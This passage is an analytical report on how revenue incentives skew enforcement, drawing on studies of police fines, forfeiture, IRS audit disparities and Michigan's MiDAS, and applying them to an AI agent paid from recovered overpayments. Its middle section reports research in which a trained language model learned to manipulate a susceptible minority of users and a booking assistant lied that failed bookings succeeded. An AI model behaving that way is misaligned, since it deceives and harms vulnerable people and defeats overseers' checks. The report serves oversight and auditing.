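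The researchers found that drivers had a 28 percent higher probability of a fine in towns where voters had rejected a tax increase, after accounting for the driver's speed, age, sex and race. Drivers from out of town bore most of the increase. Fines were also up to 10 percent larger. State troopers, who don't work for the town, reacted less to failed votes, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

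The officers did not keep any of this money. Makowsky and Stratmann trace the pressure on them from the town's elected board, which appoints the police chief, to the chief, who evaluates the officers. An operator's contract can influence an AI agent in a similar way, through the managers who set the agent's threshold.

The further a driver lived from the courthouse, the more likely both local officers and state troopers were to issue a fine. Makowsky and Stratmann attribute this to distant drivers contesting fewer tickets, which saves the officer a day in court. In the formula, those drivers have a lower q. A single average reversal rate therefore understates the problem if the enforcer can guess who will appeal.

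These results come from two months in one state, and towns that reject tax increases may differ from others in unmeasured ways. They are also limited evidence about wrongful actions, because every driver in the sample had been recorded as speeding, so most of the extra fines presumably went to people who had broken the law. The study measures the loss of leniency when a town needs money. An agency that wants to predict wrongful demands would still need to find out how many of the extra cases are correct.

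*Red ink in the rearview mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2006) followed North Carolina counties over time. Police issued significantly more tickets in the year after local revenue fell, but no fewer in years after it rose. The need for money alone doesn't explain this pattern, because ticketing should then have dropped when revenue recovered. Perhaps departments got used to the higher level. An AI agent could make such increases more persistent, because if managers lower its threshold for acting when revenue falls, the threshold stays low until someone changes it, and no one has to work harder to sustain the higher level.

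The pressure to collect fines varies widely from place to place. According to Makowsky and Graham (2021), fines and forfeitures in the middle fifth of reporting US counties equalled 7.4 percent of spending on police and courts in 2012. In the top 5 percent of counties, they equalled roughly half. An estimate from a town that depends on ticket revenue will therefore be too high for a town that doesn't.

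Removing a formal target may also change little. In a 2017 survey, 37 percent of police officers said their department used some kind of quota for arrests or tickets. The Reason Foundation reports that researchers who studied quota bans in Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee found minimal evidence that citations fell, and even found a slight rise. Departments may have kept using unwritten quotas, or the quotas may never have led to many of the tickets. The figures do not show which explanation is correct.

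### Evidence from forfeiture

Civil forfeiture gives police a more direct stake. Officers take cash, cars or other property they suspect is connected to crime, often without the owner being convicted, and many American laws let the police department keep much of the proceeds. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) compares seizure records from five states with county budgets.

They found that counties took back much of the reward. When police seized an extra dollar through a federal programme, counties cut the next year's police budget by about a dollar. For seizures under state programmes, the estimated cut was roughly 25 to 40 cents, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Counties cut more when they were running deficits.

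Police responded to the share of seizure proceeds they kept after counties took some back. Where state law let police keep 10 percentage points more of the proceeds, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, and another 9 cents in states whose counties took little back, compared with an average of $1.14. Only in those states did drug arrests rise with the legal share, by about 17 per 100,000 residents for each 10 points, compared with a national average of 446. A designer should therefore use the money the operator can expect to keep after any later budget cut or renegotiation for R, not the percentage written in the contract.

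Where police could actually keep the money, they also made a smaller share of their drug arrests for selling rather than possession. Baicker and Jacobson connect this with New York City in the 1980s, when police set up roadblocks on the southbound lanes of a motorway, where they could expect to find buyers carrying cash, instead of the northbound lanes, where sellers carried drugs. The study's weakness is that state sharing rules did not change during the years with seizure data, so it compares states that differ in many other ways.

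A change in federal law allowed a stronger test. Before 1984, the share of seizures that local police could keep ranged from none to all, depending on the state. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 let them send seizures through the federal government and receive up to 90 percent back, later reduced to 80 percent. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) compares places where the Act greatly increased the police share with places where police could already keep most of the money.

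Kantor and colleagues' estimate for drug arrests from 1984 to 1992 was positive but too imprecise to rule out no effect. From 1988 onwards, drug arrests were about 37 percent higher, while arrests for other crimes hardly changed. They suggest that departments needed several years to set up drug squads. This is plausible, but an effect that appears only after four years is less convincing than an immediate one, and the same Act also changed federal sentencing. An AI agent would not need this delay, because an operator can change a threshold in an afternoon.

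Later work suggests that police respond unevenly to financial incentives. Makowsky et al. (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, found that some kinds of arrest and seizure rose with local deficits where officials could easily keep forfeited property, but arrests of white people for drugs and drunk driving did not. Together, the forfeiture studies are good evidence that money changes what police do, but they do not reliably show by how much. They also count seizures and arrests without establishing how many of the targets were innocent.

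### Work that earns nothing

An enforcer who spends more time on rewarded work has less time for everything else. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2018) found that police departments solved significantly fewer violent and property crimes in cities that relied more heavily on fees. The relationship for violent crime was stronger in smaller cities. This is consistent with diverted time, because in a small department the officer who writes tickets may also be the one who investigates robberies.

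The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the research reports a drop of 6.1 percentage points in the share of violent crimes solved for a 1 percent increase in revenue from fines and fees. That would be a very large effect for such a small increase, so the figure makes more sense as the effect of a 1-point rise in the share of a city's revenue that comes from fines and fees. Either way, it is a correlation across nearly 6,000 cities, and a poor city might both depend on fines and have trouble solving crimes. In Good Authority, the researchers say only that they suspect departments of shifting time and resources towards revenue.

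Kantor and colleagues found a similar possible harm. Traffic deaths rose 18 to 23 percent in places where the 1984 Act gave police the largest new share of forfeitures. The researchers attribute this to officers moving from traffic patrols to drug work, but they had no direct patrol records and call the evidence suggestive.

An AI agent doesn't run short of hours in this way, and the operator can run more copies. The scarce resources are human reviewers, engineers and money for improvements, and the operator will direct these to rewarded work. In the running example, the agent could use the same wage records to find people whom the agency had underpaid, but each discovery would cost the operator $2 and earn it nothing. Answering a confused claimant's letter, or fixing an error in the records that happens to produce demands, would also cost money and earn nothing. Counting wrongful demands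 doesn't measure this neglect, so an agency should also track the unrewarded work it had before the reward began.

### How much comes from automation alone

Some of the extra enforcement would occur even if no one gained from it. In the experiment *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, 52 programmers each wrote software to issue mock speeding tickets from the same data, taken from a car's hour-long commute. As Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* points out, speeding laws look easy to automate because a driver who exceeds the limit is liable whatever the reason.

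Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which one group had to implement "the letter of the law", while others received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. The programs that followed the letter of the law issued far more tickets than a human officer probably would, because they didn't allow the 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit that most officers tolerate.

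Sampling created another problem, because the car's computer recorded speed continuously, while an officer with a speed gun takes one reading. A driver who stays above the limit for a minute produces many readings, and the programmer has to decide whether to count them as one offence or several. The statute didn't specify which, so the number of tickets depended on a choice that might look like a technical detail. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own software, all said no except one, who would accept if she could build in an exception for herself.

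The mock tickets produced no revenue to share, so the surge came from the instructions and from what the machine could measure. The experiment did not include human officers working on the same data, so the comparison with them is an informed judgement. But it still shows that a sharp rise in demands after an agency adopts an AI agent is not, by itself, evidence that the operator's pay caused the rise. An agency on a fixed budget could tell its agent to pursue every overpayment the records suggest, and it would send the same 1,000 demands as the operator on a 20 percent share.

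An agency could separate the effect of the recovery target from the effect of automation by running the agent on the same files with and without the target, and also giving those files to officers who have no target. The difference between the agent's results with and without the target is the effect of the target. The difference between the officers' results and those of the agent without a target is the effect of automation. Neither comparison measures how the contract affects the operator's managers, so the agency also needs a dated history of threshold changes to compare with changes in the operator's pay.

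The reward probably matters most after the first mistake, because an operator paid per ticket would lose income by fixing software that issues forty tickets for one minute of speeding. An agency with no stake in the money has good reason to fix it, if only to stop the complaints.

### When more enforcement is the right result

A defender of the reward can reply that the extra cases are real violations that were too expensive for human officers to pursue. Some evidence supports this. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2009) found that towns that wrote more tickets because they needed money had fewer accidents. Police tend to write more tickets where roads are dangerous, which can make tickets look useless or even harmful. Makowsky and Stratmann therefore used towns' budget shortfalls, which change the number of tickets for a reason that has little to do with the road.

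Kantor and colleagues likewise estimate that reported crime fell by about 17 percent where the 1984 Act increased the police share of forfeitures, mostly through fewer burglaries and thefts. Weighted by population, the fall was about 10 percent, and the effect shrank in the early 1990s. By contrast, *Does Forfeiture Work* (2021), published by the Institute for Justice, a campaigning law firm, concludes from data on five states that higher forfeiture proceeds neither helped police solve more crimes nor reduced drug use. The two studies cover different periods and measure different outcomes, since crime can fall through deterrence even if police solve no more of it.

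So a revenue motive can produce good enforcement, but whether it does in a given case is a factual question that can't be settled from the operator's accounts. In the example, the 300 weak files bring the operator $43,080 if only one demand in ten is right and $46,920 if nine in ten are, a difference of about 9 percent. But the public would be far better off in the second case, with 270 real overpayments found instead of 30, and 30 people wrongly pursued instead of 270.

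Deciding how much enforcement is correct also requires judging how harmful each kind of error is. Let W be the harm of a wrongful demand and M the harm of missing a real overpayment. Ignoring handling costs, a demand does more good than harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, that is, when p is greater than W/(W + M). If a wrongful demand is twice as bad as a missed overpayment, the agency should act only when p is above two-thirds. By that standard, the officers in the example were already pursuing too many cases at 0.5, and the agent makes matters worse. If a missed overpayment were nine times as bad as a wrongful demand, the cut-off would be 0.1 and even the weak files would be borderline.

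The most informative data are therefore the results of the additional cases, checked by someone who doesn't share in the money. A random sample of 50 of the 300 weak files would be enough to tell the two situations apart, since about 5 would prove right in one and about 45 in the other. The agency should check both appealed and unappealed demands. It should also check some files that the agent left alone, because only those can reveal missed violations. If the rule exists to prevent a harm such as road accidents, the agency should see whether that harm falls as enforcement rises.

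Average accuracy is a poor substitute for the error rate among the demands that only the agent made worthwhile. Suppose the agency had 4,000 strong files instead of 400, and the same 300 doubtful and 300 weak ones. About 82 percent of all the agent's demands would then be right, but nine out of ten of the demands that only it made worthwhile would still go to people who owed nothing.

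## Checking who will be chosen as a target

The reversal rate q is an average, and people differ widely in their ability to get a wrongful demand overturned. In the running example, suppose the operator knows that two people owe nothing. The first has a one in ten chance of getting a wrongful demand overturned (q = 0.1), so sending one brings the operator $142 on average. The second has a six in ten chance (q = 0.6), so sending one brings in $62 on average. Both demands are profitable, so an agent with unlimited capacity would send both. But if the contract caps the number of demands, or human reviewers can sign only a limited number, the operator earns more by choosing people who are less likely to get a demand overturned.

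### What makes someone a profitable target

When the evidence against both people is equally strong, the operator's expected gains from the two demands differ by $80 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that each demand is right. The difference is $8 if p is 90 percent and $80 if both demands are certainly wrong. So the reward gives the operator little reason to choose one person over another when both almost certainly owe money, but a strong reason when both probably don't. The operator would expect to gain as much from a demand it knows is wrong against the first person as from a demand against the second that has an 83 percent chance of being right.

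Poverty lowers q in several ways. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report on how the IRS selects audits, cites data from the National Taxpayer Advocate, the agency's internal ombudsman for taxpayers, showing that people with low incomes are more likely to have trouble reading and to speak little English. They also move more often, so they miss letters, and many have no bank account to help prove what they earned and spent. Few can afford a lawyer to contest an $800 demand, and the lawyer could easily cost more than $800. Someone who fears the authority, perhaps because a relative's immigration status is uncertain, may pay just to end the contact.

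The operator or the agency can also lower q by shortening the appeal deadline or sending letters only in English. If a demand is known to be wrong, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.1 earns the operator as much as raising its share of the money from 20 to 45 percent. An agency that would scrutinise a request for a higher fee should therefore scrutinise a new letter or a shorter deadline just as closely.

### How a model learns who will not answer

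A model can learn to target people who are unlikely to overturn a wrong demand without being told to. Suppose a developer trains a model on past cases to predict which demands end in money that the operator keeps. Let p be the chance that a person owes the money, and q the chance that someone who doesn't owe it appeals and wins. If targets pay unless they win an appeal, the operator keeps the money with probability 1 − (1 − p)q, so a model must account for both p and q to predict this well. If 30 percent of people in each of two groups owe money, demands sent to everyone would succeed 58 percent of the time in a group with q = 0.6 and 93 percent of the time in a group with q = 0.1. The model would rank the second group far higher, even though the same share of people owe money in both. Postcodes, unanswered letters and the language of an application form can all help the model tell the groups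 apart, and if the developer deletes one of these, the others remain.

The IRS had the conditions for such a loop. When a taxpayer does not reply to a mail audit, or replies without enough proof, the agency closes the case as a "default" and records it as a successful change to the return. If it has not yet paid the refund, it keeps the money. From fiscal year 2017 to 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by the agency's main system for choosing tax credit audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond. The IRS included these results in the data it fed into the model that plans how many audits of each type to do. GAO warned that the agency could therefore be selecting returns whose filers would not respond, rather than returns that were wrong.

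IRS officials accepted that some people who never replied were probably entitled to their credits. But they said earlier research had not suggested there were many, and that defaults inflated the measured error rate by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and for others. GAO did not show that the loop had changed who was audited. An AI agent that learned directly from collections would pose a greater risk, because it could find much finer patterns than a planning model that sorts audits by type.

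Those patterns can involve very small groups. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a small language model was trained on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but 2 percent approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The model learned to encourage that 2 percent and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions of the susceptible users did not say they were gullible.

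Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change, and the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse on them than the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying but talked users out of booking instead.

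The users were simulated, and the models were small even for 2024, so an agency can't use the experiment to estimate how often a current agent would do this. It does show that training can lead a model to single out a small susceptible minority without anyone intending it. A reward for money collected has the same structure, because people who pay without objecting reinforce the agent's behavior, as approving users did in the experiment.

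### Tax audits by race

The most detailed evidence on how an objective determines who is targeted comes from studies of American tax audits. IRS examiners do not keep a share of what they find, so these studies show the effect of the objective separately from that of personal gain. An audit is an investigation rather than a demand, though it can freeze a refund that a poor family needs for rent.

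*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated upper and lower bounds for the true difference in audit rates. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

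Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims but faced 43 percent of EITC audits, according to Fortune (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* attributes 78 percent of the gap to higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants, and only about 14 percent to Black taxpayers more often claiming a credit that the IRS audits heavily.

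Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to work out how much tax people in each group had underreported. The IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting, so larger errors by Black claimants did not explain the difference in audit rates either.

They then simulated two objectives, each time auditing 1.45 percent of EITC claimants. The first was to find overclaimed credits, which was the stated purpose of the IRS's main selection system for these returns. The second was to find as much underreported tax as possible, from any source. They ran each simulation twice, once with a model's predictions and once with perfect knowledge of what an audit would find.

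| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Known credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Known total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reversed the gap. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and this mistake is more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules prevent an unmarried person from claiming a partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of underreported tax usually come from hidden business income, and the claimants who hide the most are disproportionately not Black.

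Bad data widened the gap between the two audit rates. The gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, but it was about 1.75 with predictions. The birth records that the IRS uses to check claims about children lack the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. A father who is entitled to claim a child may therefore look like a risk because the child's birth record is incomplete.

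The IRS had a practical reason for its objective. Auditing an EITC return cost an average of $369.70 if the return had substantial business income and $23.09 if it didn't. Changing the objective to total underreporting would have raised the agency's costs almost tenfold for the same number of these audits. But the average return selected by the prediction model would have contained $10,164 of underreported tax instead of $5,952, a gain many times the extra cost of the audit.

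The details of the IRS's selection system are confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues inferred its behaviour partly from how closely their own credit model reproduced it. They warn that counting the cost of an audit could lead the agency to choose people because they are unlikely to object, since audits cost least when nobody replies and an agency that minimises cost would avoid people who contest vigorously. They do not show that the IRS chose people for this reason.

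### Tax audits by income

A similar reversal occurs between rich and poor taxpayers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses random audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare models that predict whether a tax return contains any error above $200 with models that predict the size of the error in dollars. Each model selected 0.644 percent of taxpayers. The simple model in the first row below approximates the IRS's historical method. A random forest is a more flexible model that combines many decision trees.

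| Model and what it predicts | Underreported tax found per year | Audits of compliant taxpayers | Where audits fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, any error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | Mostly higher incomes |
| Random forest, any error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | Lower-middle and middle incomes, none in the top fifth |
| Random forest, dollars | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | Mostly higher incomes |

The flexible model was better at finding people who had made an error, but it brought in half as much tax because it found more of them among people with lower incomes, whose returns are simpler and whose errors are easier to predict. An overseer who saw only the improved accuracy would have missed this shift in who was selected.

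Selecting audits by predicted dollars raised more money and shifted audits toward people with higher incomes, but almost a quarter of those audits went to people who had complied. Whether the gains justify auditing compliant people depends on how much an audit harms them, and the study measured the agency's costs but not the taxpayers'.

Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million and selected the returns with the highest ratio of gain to cost. Audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes, even with the model that predicts dollars. An audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. The IRS also treated a failure to reply to a mail audit as an admission, which kept those cases cheap. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that the IRS had judged up to 75 percent of audited EITC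 claimants noncompliant because they did not reply, the letter could not be delivered or the reply was insufficient.

An AI agent could weaken this incentive to target the poor. If it made auditing a complicated business return nearly as cheap as sending a letter about a tax credit, pursuing larger sums would bring in more relative to the cost. However, wealthy targets can hire lawyers to dispute the result, and the agency would still need people to answer them, so the AI would reduce the cost of opening such a case much more than the cost of winning it.

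### When money points at the rich

An agency that maximises revenue may target the rich rather than the weak. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra $1 spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, against $5 for taxpayers in the bottom half. Black and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but they counted only the examiner's time and took the best ratios first under a small budget, while Boning and colleagues drew on the agency's internal accounts and enforcement records. Two agencies that both say they maximise "return on investment" could therefore audit very different people.

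The running example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the second person, with q = 0.6, is wealthy and the demand is for $8,000 instead of $800. The operator's 20 percent share is then $1,600, and a demand known to be wrong brings in $638 on average, more than four times the $142 from the person who rarely appeals. Under a fixed bounty per demand, the operator would instead choose the person it could beat at the lowest cost.

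*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) provides further evidence that rewards can steer audits towards people with high incomes. The study used data from random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an agency that chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and learned from the results after a delay. The reward was the amount of tax that each audit added. Methods that earned more reward selected people with higher incomes.

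Their main finding is that an agency that checks only the returns where it expects money learns little about everyone else. A method that always picked the returns with the highest predicted reward found $43.6 million over the whole period, compared with $12.7 million for purely random selection. But its model's estimate of average underreporting in the whole population was off by about 16 percent. An agency using such a method may then treat the gap in its knowledge as evidence that it chose the right targets.

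Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced the bias to about 6 percent. The researchers' own method sorted returns into bands by predicted reward and drew at random within each band, more often from the higher bands. Because they knew the chance of choosing each return, they could give more weight to the kinds that were rarely chosen. The method found $41.5 million with almost no bias, but its estimates varied more than three times as much from one simulation to the next as those of the purely reward-seeking method. An agency with a small audit budget might need several years of results before it could rely on the estimates.

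### What the IRS has changed

In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially cut mail audits of certain tax credits and acknowledged that relying too heavily on audits to resolve basic errors can cause people to lose credits they are entitled to. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows that the division handling these returns started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, down 53 percent from 183,607 the year before, while its other audits more than doubled.

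The agency also introduced a new scoring model, filled in many missing records of parents, and planned two machine learning trials. The first tests a model that would replace the existing rules for checking claims about children. The second, which began in August 2024, tests the approach that Elzayn and colleagues recommended by looking for false business expenses on returns that claim credits. It uses mail audits, which could reduce the cost of these cases but would also bring back the problem of people who don't reply.

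Cutting audits does not necessarily make selection fairer. If the IRS had cut audits of Black and other EITC claimants by the same 53 percent, the 2014 audit rate would have fallen from 3.00 to about 1.4 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to about 0.5 percent for the others. Black claimants would still have faced audits nearly three times as often. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and was waiting for most audits to close before it estimated the race of the people selected. In January 2025 the IRS said it planned to calculate its success rate with and without defaults, as GAO had recommended, but GAO still listed that recommendation and its five others as open.

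News from 2026 suggests pressure in the other direction. *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported in September that audits still fall mostly on those two groups. The improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Such figures invite calls for more audits of claimants. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency has also lost thousands of auditors and other staff, and that its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. The IRS has long said it audits many EITC claimants by mail because it lacks resources, so the loss of experienced examiners could push it back towards those audits.

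### Who pays the fines

Police fines add a direct financial motive, which the tax studies lack. In Massachusetts, drivers from out of town received most of the extra tickets. They are hard to classify as weak, since many were presumably well off, but they had no courthouse nearby and couldn't vote in the town that fined them.

Other evidence suggests that race affects who is targeted. Makowsky et al. found that local revenue from fines and forfeitures rose faster with arrests of Black and Hispanic people than with drug arrests of white people. The study also linked local deficits to arrests, including those of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution. This fits the prediction that enforcers who need money target people who are less able to resist. But police may already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily for other reasons, in which case a new drive for revenue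 would fall hardest on the people who live there.

People can also resist enforcement by voting. Michael Sances and Hye Young You studied more than 9,000 American cities in *Who Pays for Government?* (2017) and found that those with a larger share of Black residents relied more on fines for revenue. The connection was weaker where the city council had Black members. Cities with and without Black councillors differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that representation protected residents. Still, it suggests that an overseer should ask whether the people an agent pursues have any say over the body that deploys it.

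The best-known case is Ferguson, Missouri, where the US Justice Department published its investigation of the police and municipal court in 2015. City officials had repeatedly urged the police chief to bring in more money from fines. Black people made up 67 percent of the population but received 90 percent of the citations from 2012 to 2014. They were also 68 percent less likely than others to have the court dismiss their cases. Because the city treated the court as a source of revenue, this low dismissal rate is more likely to mean that people could not get a fair hearing than that the charges were unusually well founded. A low reversal rate for an AI agent's decisions could likewise mean either that the decisions were sound or that people could not get a fair review.

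### A comparison an overseer can run

An overseer can test whether an agent prefers to target people who are unlikely to contest its decisions. The test compares people against whom the evidence is equally strong, and it doesn't require access to the agent's code.

1. Estimate p for each person from cases that someone independent has examined, including cases chosen at random.
2. Sort people into narrow bands of p, such as 0.45 to 0.55.
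3. Within each band, compare how often the agent acts against people in different groups, for example those with and without a representative, or those who write in English and those who do not.
4. Have someone independent re-examine a sample of the demands in each group, find the wrongful ones, and calculate what share of them the targets had already got overturned. This gives q for each group.

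Suppose two groups of 1,000 people all have a p of about 0.5, and the agent produces these results (again with invented figures):

| | Group that often contests (q = 0.6) | Group that rarely contests (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demands sent | 300 | 600 |
| Wrongful demands | 150 | 300 |
| Wrongful demands overturned | 90 | 30 |
| Share of all demands overturned | 30% | 5% |

Half the demands were wrong in both groups, and the agent wrongly pursued twice as many people in the second. An overseer who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that the agent was far more accurate with the second group. The warning sign is a high action rate combined with a low q. If the gap shrinks when the agent runs without its recovery target, the target is probably causing part of it.

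Estimating p from past collections can make the test unreliable. Those records count people who never replied as people who owed money, so the agent's preference for them will look justified. The overseer can follow GAO's recommendation to the IRS and calculate the success rate three ways: with all cases, without any defaults, and without only those defaults in which the taxpayer never replied. If the ranking of the groups differs between the three, the overseer should not trust the p values until someone has investigated a sample of the cases with no reply.

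Even honest estimates of p can be less accurate for one group, as with the missing fathers in the birth records. An agent could then treat equal scores equally and still pursue more innocent people in that group. For this reason Elzayn and colleagues compared people by how much tax they had actually underreported, rather than by a risk score. Nobody knows the actual figure for people whom the agency did not audit, but a random sample gets round this:

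audit rate at a given level of violation = (share of the group's audited members at that level × the group's audit rate) ÷ share of the whole group at that level

Suppose an agency audits 3 percent of a group, and 20 percent of those audited have a serious violation. If a random sample indicates that 10 percent of the whole group has one, the agency audits 6 percent of the group's serious violators. The overseer can do the same calculation for other groups and for people with no violation. Both comparisons are worth running because the first can reveal unequal treatment of equal scores and the second can reveal unequal scores.

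Wide bands cause a different error. In a band from 0.3 to 0.7, one group's cases may cluster near the top and another's near the bottom, which would justify different action rates. A similar problem affects a simpler test that compares how often searches or audits find something. In Ferguson, police were more than twice as likely to search Black drivers during stops, but found contraband on them 26 percent less often than on white drivers. That is strong evidence that officers searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion. But equal contraband rates would not have cleared the police, because searches of a group with many obvious cases can have a high overall success rate even if officers also search some members on flimsy grounds.

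An agency may have good reason to pursue an $8,000 overpayment before an $80 one, so the overseer should compare people with similar amounts at stake as well as similar p. This choice can change the result, so the overseer should make it before seeing the data.

Categories such as race and income may also miss the people at risk. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2 percent of users were susceptible. Suppose an agent's demands are wrong 50 percent of the time for a vulnerable 2 percent of people and 10 percent of the time for everyone else. The overall error rate is then 10.8 percent, and few overseers would notice the difference. The overseer can instead train a separate model to predict who will contest a demand, then compare error rates between the people it ranks least likely to do so and those it ranks most likely. The operator must not have access to that model, because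 it could also be used to find easy targets.

Finally, an operator can pass the test while making more wrongful demands. In the table above, it could equalise the two action rates by sending 300 more demands to the group that often contests, about 150 of which would be wrongful. An agency that writes this comparison into a contract should also limit the total number of wrongful demands.

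## Checking whether the agent can create or inflate its own results

The calculations so far treat p, the chance that a demand is right, as a fixed property of each file. But an enforcer paid by results can also change what goes into the files, or how much they have to prove. There are four ways to raise the score without finding any more of the violations that the rule was meant to catch:

1. Inducing offences: the enforcer causes a breach that would not otherwise have happened.
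2. Inventing evidence: the enforcer puts something false in the record.
3. Lowering the standard of proof: the record is true, but it proves less than the decision requires.
4. Pressing targets to settle: the enforcer makes paying cheaper than contesting, so nobody tests the evidence.

An auditor who compares files with the facts would catch invented evidence but could miss an offence the agent induced, because the breach happened and was recorded accurately.

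### Thief-takers and staged crimes

From 1692 the English government paid £40 for catching a highway robber and prosecuting him to conviction, and it later offered the same reward for burglars and other offenders. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752 it added £100 for street robberies in and near London. The combined £140 would cover more than three years' expenses for an artisan family, but judges usually divided each reward among several people (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022, *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*).

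The rewards attracted thief-takers, private businessmen who already charged owners a fee to return their stolen goods. Some became thief-makers, including members of Stephen McDaniel's gang, who staged crimes and arranged for innocent men to be convicted. The gang's practices caused a scandal in 1754. They combined two of the four methods by staging a robbery to create an offence and using perjury to supply a culprit.

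The gang won these cases even though an independent court decided them, because the people who stood to gain from a conviction also supplied the witnesses. Landes and Posner expected framing people to be unprofitable, but few of the accused could defend themselves well. Defence lawyers became a regular part of London trials partly because judges had grown wary of thief-takers' testimony.

Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have paid too much attention to the gangs. Their study of 2,251 rewards suggests a milder and more widespread effect. The money seems to have influenced how serious a crime witnesses described more than whether the jury convicted anyone. A jury could spare a defendant's life by convicting him of a lesser offence, but then nobody received a reward. Between 1720 and 1751, London's main criminal court convicted 52.8 percent of accused highway robbers on the full charge,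 compared with 32.6 percent of defendants across all offences. But when partial convictions are included, the conviction rate for rewarded offences was not unusually high. In 1786 a judge complained that a witness in a reward case had "strained the evidence". Nobody knows how many robberies really took place, so some of the difference in full convictions may reflect the crimes themselves.

The government kept paying £40 rewards after the McDaniel scandal. It paid about 300 a year in the early 1780s, more than twice as many as in the sampled years before the scandal, and did not abolish them until 1818.

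An enforcer can also induce offences by how it designs what it polices. If a city shortens the yellow light at a junction with a red-light camera, more drivers will cross on red, and every photograph will be accurate. The short yellow doesn't prove that anyone wanted the fines, since an engineer may have made a mistake or been trying to improve traffic flow. To establish a motive, an investigator would need to know who changed the timing, when, and what they knew about the revenue. Similarly, an AI agent that drafts a benefits agency's forms could cause claimants to misreport their income by leaving it unclear whether "income" means pay before or after tax.

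### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* on FindLaw, MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules that people had programmed, so it was not a learning agent.

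The rules lowered the standard of proof twice, first in deciding whether the agency had overpaid someone. Claimants reported their income by the week, but the software often had only a quarterly total from the employer, which it spread evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. The software would treat her as having earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including the eight in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

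The second time was when the software decided whether the claimant had intended to deceive. It sent a questionnaire and recorded fraud if the claimant did not reply. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, claimants had ten days to reply, and some questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer used. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. The plaintiffs said the demands were regularly between $10,000 and $50,000.

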